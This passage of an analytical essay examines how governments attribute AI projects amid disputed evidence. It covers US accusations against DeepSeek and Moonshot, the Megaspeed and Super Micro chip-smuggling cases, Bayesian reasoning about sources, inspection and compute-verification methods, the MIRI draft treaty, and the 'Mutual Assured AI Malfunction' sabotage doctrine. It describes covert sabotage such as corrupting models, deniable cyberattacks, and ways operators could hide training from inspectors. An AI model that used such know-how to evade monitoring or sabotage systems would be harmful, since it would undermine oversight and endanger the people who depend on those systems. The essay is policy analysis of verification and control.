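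An AI company can search its own records for these signs, but other outsiders have only the agencies' conclusions. The part of the advisory about DeepSeek contains no account records, and its only footnote cites DeepSeek's own technical report for a training cost that the agencies call misleading. The agencies may also have relied on the American companies' records, in which case their agreement with Anthropic adds little independent evidence. They do have a reason to withhold the records, since publishing them could help the copiers avoid detection. But round-the-clock use alone is weak evidence, because a business with automated customer service would show the same pattern.

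Outsiders can check the advisory's dates, and some are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither could have helped to train R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, because DeepSeek kept updating both under similar names. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it suggests that nobody carefully checked one of the advisory's most specific passages.

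On whether the Chinese government directed the companies, the agencies say only that the companies acted "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent on ODNI's scale, and the agencies give no reason for the judgment where they state it. Even if they are right, knowing about the companies' actions is different from ordering them, a distinction that also mattered in *Corfu Channel*.

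China called the accusations "groundless" and a case of double standards, according to AFP's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026). It has a point about double standards, though this is not evidence that the Chinese companies did not copy. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. The agencies list xAI's Grok among the models they say Chinese companies copied.

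### Moonshot's chips in Thailand

In 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched the best American ones. A White House official then accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. China disputed the accusation and Moonshot did not respond, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

Remote use does not by itself show that Moonshot broke the rules. For years Washington let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. The Commerce Department did not announce a rule to restrict such rentals until November 2026. The rule also requires licences for many chips sent to Thailand and four other countries, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed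 Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

So even a complete record of Moonshot's work on chips in Thailand might show only that it had rented them. To support the word "illegally", the official would have to show how the chips got there, for example through a buyer secretly acting for Moonshot. In *The Straits Times*'s account, the official names neither a seller nor a data centre.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rents computing capacity to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. In September 2024 a US Commerce Department official inspected its data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a *New York Times* investigation from October 2025, reports that officials feared the boxes would be shipped on after the inspection.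 They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive proof. Unopened boxes are weak evidence of smuggling, because a data centre still being fitted out would also have them.

Nvidia said at the time that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of diversion, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*.

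On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had been passing information to Beijing. According to *The New Indian Express* (2026), China called the report "groundless speculation", and Nvidia said that the smuggling allegations had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". *Hindustan Times* reported that Megaspeed said it could not respond to "a media trial" and would welcome a formal investigation based on evidence.

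Much of the publicity was about Alice Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November and later returned. Their relationship is not evidence of where the chips went.

On 17 November, the Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline that made Nvidia's claim to have debunked the smuggling allegations look much weaker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) records that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation, which was still open. Nvidia may have stopped selling to Megaspeed as a precaution, but its public denial in October 2025 came four months later.

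*The New York Times* also reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If so, the department was letting chips go to a company it had investigated.

The timeline does not prove the accusation either. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the departments identified no charges and no specific regulations or goods. According to NDTV Profit's *'Probe Began In 2024'*, Singapore police found too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over suspected false declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that understated her involvement. They were still investigating the company.

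American officials disagreed about the evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her, and Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said that investigators had reached no conclusion, according to CNN reporting cited by MeriTalk. This may not contradict the earlier report, because an intelligence agency can think something probable on evidence too weak to convict anyone. But the October report told readers only that officials had "concluded" that she had been recruited. Even if she did inform Beijing, Beijing may not have directed her company's chip purchases.

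On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it American goods and will probably not get one. It also listed Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), cites a "significant risk" that the listed companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, which could be true even if the department was right about the risk.

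An unnamed source cited in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* said Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity from Megaspeed and other companies, and that such payments were common in the industry. The payments show a close business relationship, but a company renting capacity lawfully might pay in the same way.

Suppose the department listed every company it thought had a 30 per cent chance of diverting chips. If its estimates were accurate, 70 per cent of those companies would be innocent. That might be sensible for a restriction the government can lift later, but a listing on this basis would not prove that a company had smuggled chips.

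### The Super Micro case in court

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two other men with illegally diverting servers to China. According to Haqqin.az's *Контрабанда на миллиарды*, prosecutors allege in the indictment that the men directed orders worth about $2.5 billion to a company in Southeast Asia, and that servers worth at least $510 million went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Some headlines wrongly gave $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled servers.

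Prosecutors say the group filled space with dummy servers to fool inspectors. One of the men, Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels from real servers so he could stick them on the dummies.

This is also a reason to give less weight to Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that a data centre is diverting chips. If every honest centre would pass an inspection and 80 per cent of dishonest ones would too, passing should lower that chance only to 44 per cent.

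Prosecutors cannot convict Liaw on evidence that the jury never sees. His lawyers can question the witnesses and ask for documents. If some of the evidence is classified, a 1980 law lets the judge accept a summary instead, but only if Liaw could defend himself about as well with the summary as with the evidence itself. If the government still refuses to disclose something the judge thinks the defence needs, the judge can dismiss the charge. The officials who accused DeepSeek and Moonshot faced no such penalty for withholding their evidence.

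Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 and Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The third man has not appeared in court, and prosecutors have not charged the company. The court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

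Sun pleaded guilty to four felonies, including conspiracy to violate export controls. An innocent man would seldom do that, so his plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed. It is weaker evidence against Liaw, because a defendant who pleads guilty may hope to get a lighter sentence by helping to convict someone else.

A conviction would establish that servers went to China illegally and that Liaw helped to send them. Prosecutors do not have to prove who used the servers or what for, because the crime is exporting them without a licence. So the trial could end without showing whether the buyers were training a chatbot or working for the army.

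## Methods for attributing an AI project when evidence and denial are disputed

Suppose a satellite company photographs a new data centre that draws 50 MW, enough to run about 50,000 H100-equivalents. The host country's government says a private company owns the site and rents out its chips. A rival government says the site houses a secret military AI project. The probabilities in this invented case are illustrative.

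Nobody disputes that the cluster exists, because the site is several times larger than the smallest that satellites can usually find. The two governments disagree about what it is for and who directs it. Both descriptions could be true, because a private company can own a data centre and rent part of it to an army. The rival government needs to make a claim that evidence could refute. Suppose it says that the defence ministry uses most of the site to train a military model. If one in twenty sites like this houses such a project, a listener should start with a 5 per cent probability that the claim is true.

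### Counting the sources

The rival has three reports. One of its agents has heard that army officers run the site, an allied intelligence service has warned of a military project there, and a newspaper has quoted officials who say the same. Suppose each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the three are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the probability rises from 5 to 59 per cent. If all three repeat what one engineer said, they count as one report, and the probability rises only to 14 per cent.

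Often a listener does not know whether reports share a source. Suppose a source would report a project 60 per cent of the time if it existed and 20 per cent of the time if it did not. If there were no project, three independent sources would all report one less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but three reports that repeat the same mistaken engineer would occur 20 per cent of the time. An even chance of a shared source should therefore lower the listener's estimate that the project exists from 59 to 17 per cent, close to the 14 per cent for reports known to share a source. Even a 10 per cent chance of a shared source lowers it to 33 per cent.

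Analysts try to trace each report to the person or instrument that first observed something. Dates can help, because an agent who reports a rumour after a newspaper has published it may only have read the article. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source. If three reports all put the project on the third floor of a two-storey building, they almost certainly have the same origin.

An accuser should also count the sources that heard nothing, though it has little reason to mention them. If a fourth intelligence service had equally good access and no report of a project, the odds that the project exists would halve, and the probability based on three independent reports would fall from 59 to 42 per cent.

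Independent evidence does not help settle a dispute if it only confirms what both sides accept. Purchase records, a photograph of the cooling plant and an electricity bill may come from three separate sources, but they all show that the cluster exists, which the host admits.

If the rival's analysts find that all three reports came from the engineer, the probability is 14 per cent, and they still do not know whether he saw the project himself.

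### Asking the host in private

The rival can question the host before accusing it in public, and it learns most by asking a question to which it already knows part of the answer. Suppose an intercepted invoice shows that the defence ministry rents a tenth of the site. This is weak evidence, since ordinary cloud companies have military customers too. The rival asks who the main customers are, without mentioning the ministry, and the host sends a list that leaves the ministry out.

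A guilty host would probably leave the ministry out, but an innocent one might also do so to keep an ordinary defence contract secret. If 70 per cent of guilty hosts and 35 per cent of innocent ones would leave it out, the omission doubles the odds of guilt and raises the probability to 24 per cent. The rival now knows that the host will mislead it about the site, but not why. If the rival asks about the ministry by name, the host will realise that someone has been reading its invoices.

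The United States and China have begun to set up a channel that could be used to raise such questions. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. They had already held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

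In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said either side could use the channel to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The statements do not define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. A data centre quietly training a model would not meet that description. The rival could raise it in the dialogue instead, but the two statements do not oblige the host to answer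 or let the rival check what it says.

The same weakness affects real incidents. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, supports a hotline but thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A hotline can deliver a denial quickly, which may matter a great deal in a crisis, but a guilty government could send the same denial.

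Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and planned to meet next in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Neither country could easily check from outside whether the other was keeping to this agreement. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The two governments can therefore discuss a suspected project, but they have not agreed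 on how to inspect one.

### Inspecting the site and interviewing its staff

If the host agrees to go beyond talks, the rival can choose among several tests, each of which also reveals information the rival did not ask for.

| Test | What it could show about the 50 MW site | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Private question | Whether the host's account fits facts the rival already has | To the host, what the rival suspects and perhaps how it knows |
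| Challenge inspection | How many chips there are, of what kind, and who works with them | The layout, guards and power supply, which would help an attacker |
| Managed access | One agreed fact, such as how the chips are connected | Which rooms and machines the host most wants to cover up |
| Staff interviews | What the project is for and who gives the orders | The names, skills and grievances of people a foreign agency might recruit |
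| Chip-use records | How the operator says it used the site's capacity | When it runs experiments and how often its equipment fails |
| Re-running declared workloads | Whether those records are true | The code, data and model, unless the host keeps control of them |

A challenge inspection works best on things that are hard to remove quickly. An operator could not easily remove 50,000 chips before inspectors arrived, but it could delete a military model in minutes or send a copy to another building. Inspectors who found only commercial software that day could not rule out that a military model had been there earlier or was stored elsewhere.

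The host may also refuse an unrestricted visit to protect other secrets, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Managed access limits what inspectors ask to see. For example, they could check the speed of the cables between the machines while covers hid everything else, because chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Slow cables would nearly refute the claim that the site is training a large model. Fast cables would leave the probability at 24 per cent, because commercial developers train models too and the finding would fit both accounts.

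Staff could say who uses the model and why, which no one can learn from a cable. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers and place auditors from the two countries inside some high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

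The draft would also let the researcher's own government oversee the interview, to prevent misconduct. That protects researchers from bullying or recruitment by foreign agents, but makes them less likely to contradict their government. In January 2003 UN inspectors requested private interviews with about a dozen Iraqis, and none would speak without an Iraqi official present. If two engineers at the data centre say in front of an official that their work is commercial, the rival learns almost nothing, because engineers on a military project would say the same.

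Interviewers can learn a little more by questioning people separately about routine details, such as who approves overtime or which team uses the chips at night. A government that has rehearsed a cover story may not have prepared those answers, but conflicting answers may also result from bad memory.

### Checking what the chips have run

Inspectors could answer the question more directly from records of chip use. The operator lists every job, with its code and data, the chips it used and when it ran. During a long training run, the operator also saves snapshots of the unfinished model. An inspector picks two consecutive snapshots at random and, starting from the first, repeats the declared work on chips outside the operator's control. If the result matches the second snapshot, the operator has very probably described that part of the run truthfully. The inspector has to allow for small differences,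 because large training runs are seldom exactly repeatable.

An inspector can catch a dishonest operator by re-running a random sample of the entries rather than all of them. If 5 per cent of the entries are false, 60 re-runs have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. If only 1 per cent are false, 60 re-runs have a 45 per cent chance, and the inspector needs about 300 to reach 95 per cent.

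Re-running the listed jobs can show that they are real, but not that the list is complete. To check completeness, inspectors have to compare the list with the site's total computing, which they can estimate from its power use or from devices on the chips. Small gaps in the list matter at this scale. MIRI researchers estimate that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. At the same rate, 1 per cent of the chips at the 50 MW site could do it in just over three weeks, and the whole site in under six hours.

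If the operator's records account for nearly all the site's capacity and every re-run matches, how far this clears the host depends on when the records began. If the operator started keeping them only after the rival complained, a guilty host would have had time to move the project. If 60 per cent of guilty hosts and 90 per cent of innocent ones would then pass, the probability that the host is guilty falls from 24 to 17 per cent. If tamper-proof devices had kept the records since the site opened, perhaps only 10 per cent of guilty hosts would pass, and the probability would fall to 3 per cent.

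Neither result fully establishes what the model is for. A re-run can show that the site trained a general model on text and computer code, as a chatbot company would. But an army could use the same model to plan operations, and nothing in the computation would show whether the model was meant for a chatbot or for an army.

### Separating the answer from other secrets

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, looks for ways to reduce what such tests expose. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size.

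Daley's main proposal is "filterability". He wants the equipment and the institution to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, instead of relying on the inspectors' usual promise to ignore whatever they see outside their remit. He also wants the inspected side to be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to state in advance what a device can reveal beyond the agreed answer. They would then test how much it leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data.

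For the 50 MW site, such a device might report only whether any job had exceeded the agreed size. Even a daily yes or no could leak information, because it would eventually show how often the operator trains large models, and so perhaps when the next training run is due. Daley points out that a rival could combine such reports with satellite images and data on hiring and power use, and could store them until better AI systems could extract more from them.

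He therefore warns that better monitoring can increase the fear of espionage and make agreement harder. If the host fears what hourly records would show, it may offer weekly totals instead. The rival objects that weekly totals could hide a six-hour run, and asks for more access. The host then has more reason to fear spying and offers less. Better analysis of the limited data may help the rival find a hidden run, but it also helps the rival infer the host's secrets.

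Politicians can prolong a dispute over evidence by demanding certainty. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed the inspections. Similarly, a government can calculate that 300 re-runs would catch more cheating than 60, but the calculation doesn't settle how much undetected cheating it should accept.

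Daley proposes testing the monitoring methods before governments have settled their positions. Testers would agree in advance what kind of cheating they were trying to detect, disclose who was paying them, and have others repeat the work. A panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trusted, would handle the sensitive tests. It would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain those conclusions were. A similar panel might examine an accuser's file and report how many independent sources it contains, although Daley does not suggest this.

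Such a panel, like a special advocate for a state, needs the trust of both governments, and Daley accepts that it would achieve nothing without that trust. He also says that filterability is unproven against a hostile state, because researchers have so far measured and reduced leaks in only six limited tasks. The one encouraging precedent he gives is a group of scientists who took two decades to develop the monitoring later used for the nuclear test ban.

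He infers his vicious circle from past arms control, and nobody has yet observed it in an AI agreement. It is plausible if the host's fear of spying grows faster than its interest in being cleared. But a host that expects an attack unless it can prove its innocence might accept a good deal of spying.

Filterability also suits some accusations better than others. A device can measure and report the size of a training run but not whether the run was military, so the rival would first have to restate its accusation as one about size.

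### Who would judge under MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty does this by law. Members would have to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations without special permission. Anyone who exceeded that limit without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever they said they were doing. If the treaty applied to the 50 MW site, the rival would have to show only that the site was undeclared or had exceeded the limit, not that the ministry was its customer. The drawback is that a company could fall under the same presumption for training an oversized translation program.

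A member that suspected another would first ask for an explanation, which would be due within five days. If it was not satisfied, it could take the matter to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council could order a challenge inspection on "credible information", and the accused would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. These searches might stop someone from removing chips, but they would not stop someone from sending a model over a network.

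Every Council member would have to approve an inspection, and the draft makes no exception for an accused member. China could therefore block an inspection if the 50 MW site were on its territory, while Brazil would have no vote if the site were in Brazil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to stop it.

The MIRI paper says its arrangement reflects the power of the two countries, which could still rely on their own intelligence and the routine monitoring of declared sites. But a challenge inspection would be most useful at an undeclared site, and a member hiding something there would have the strongest reason to veto it.

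The draft also protects sources unevenly. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, members would have to offer them and their families asylum, and the treaty's technical body could reveal their names only when strictly necessary. But another clause requires that body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Beijing would therefore receive a Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese site, and the details might identify the engineer even without a name. The draft does not explain how to reconcile the two clauses.

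An American agency that gave the technical body a secret tip about China would have the same problem. The IAEA can check a tip without telling the accused where it came from, but here the accused would receive the tip itself. Each power would probably withhold its best intelligence, so the other members would often judge an accusation without it.

If peaceful measures failed, a member could take "Protective Actions" on "credible evidence" that someone was building or about to build superintelligence. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The member would judge the evidence for itself, and the draft's definitions do not include "credible evidence". The member would have to publish a statement naming the target and the conditions for stopping, but would not have to publish the evidence. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but its decisions require consensus,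 so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

The authors reply that no treaty can stop a state from acting when it feels threatened, and that explicit rules deter cheats and limit abuse. They set short deadlines so that governments might wait for a ruling. This is reasonable, but a rival that put the probability at 17 per cent could not tell from the draft whether its evidence was good enough to justify an attack.

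### Sabotage as a substitute for agreement

Some strategists think rivals will sabotage threatening AI projects with or without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

One argument for deterrence starts with a state that tries to get far enough ahead in AI to dominate all others. Its rivals have a strong motive to stop the project, because the state could dominate them if it succeeded and would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. Data centres are easy to damage, and burying one would make it take three to five times as long to build. If every state knows that its rivals would disable such a project, none has much reason to start one, and states don't need to negotiate a treaty first.

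One proposal describes a ladder of responses that starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on cooling or power come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres and then wider hostilities. The proposal describes physical attacks as unlikely to be necessary, but recommends building data centres far from cities in case they happen.

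A rival has to know where a project is, that it threatens other states, and how close it is to success before it can sabotage it. Hendrycks and his co-authors are confident that espionage can reveal this, and say that a flaw in Slack or the iPhone that is unknown to its maker would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That may be true of companies, but a secret military project could ban phones and keep its computers off the internet.

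They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Stuxnet shows that an attacker can reach isolated machines, but it is a less useful precedent for attribution because inspectors were already visiting the enrichment plant at Natanz and outsiders knew what the centrifuges did. The rival in the hypothetical case does not know what most of the 50,000 chips are doing.

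The theory does not require the rival to be right. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". A simple rule shows how little evidence such a belief might need. Suppose sabotaging a real project would prevent a harm H, and sabotaging an innocent site would cause a harm F. If the sabotage always works and we ignore retaliation by a guilty state, a rival with probability p should attack when

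p × H > (1 − p) × F

If H is ten times F, the rival should attack at any probability above 9 per cent. It would therefore attack the 50 MW site at 17 per cent, despite an 83 per cent chance that the host is telling the truth. If H is a hundred times F, any probability above 1 per cent is enough. The rival could then attack every site of this kind at the starting figure of 5 per cent, without evidence about any particular one, and would be wrong 19 times out of 20. Governments that accept the theory may well put H that high, because it deals with domination and human extinction.

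F can be large too. The site and its chips would be worth about $1.9 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of the average cost of AI data centres. The site's customers might include hospitals. The host could retaliate, and an innocent host might decide that it needed a secret project. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and better-hidden effort to build a bomb.

Deterrence also fails to protect a state that a rival wrongly suspects. Unlike a guilty host, that state has no project it can abandon to avoid an attack. It can only offer proof of its innocence, which the rival may not accept.

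The paper's best answer is that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. A host that fears an attack has a reason to open its records, and a rival that can inspect does not have to rely on espionage. The paper also suggests, as a speculative idea, that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the operator was building a dangerous model. This would be one form of Daley's filterability. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system and agree on what counted as dangerous.

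Low-level sabotage would do less harm if the accusation were false, but the host would then have to work out whether it had been attacked, and by whom. The paper says every state should know that its rivals are ready to strike, so that nobody misreads an attack. It also recommends cyberattacks that leave few traces, and notes that training runs are unpredictable enough to provide cover. If a run at the 50 MW site fails, the host may not know whether a rival caused it. It might wrongly blame the rival for a faulty cable. It might also mistake an attack for a cable fault, in which case the attack would deter nobody.

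An attack that destroyed the site would probably also destroy its chip-use records. The rival could then keep claiming that the project had been real, and the host would have lost its best evidence against that claim.
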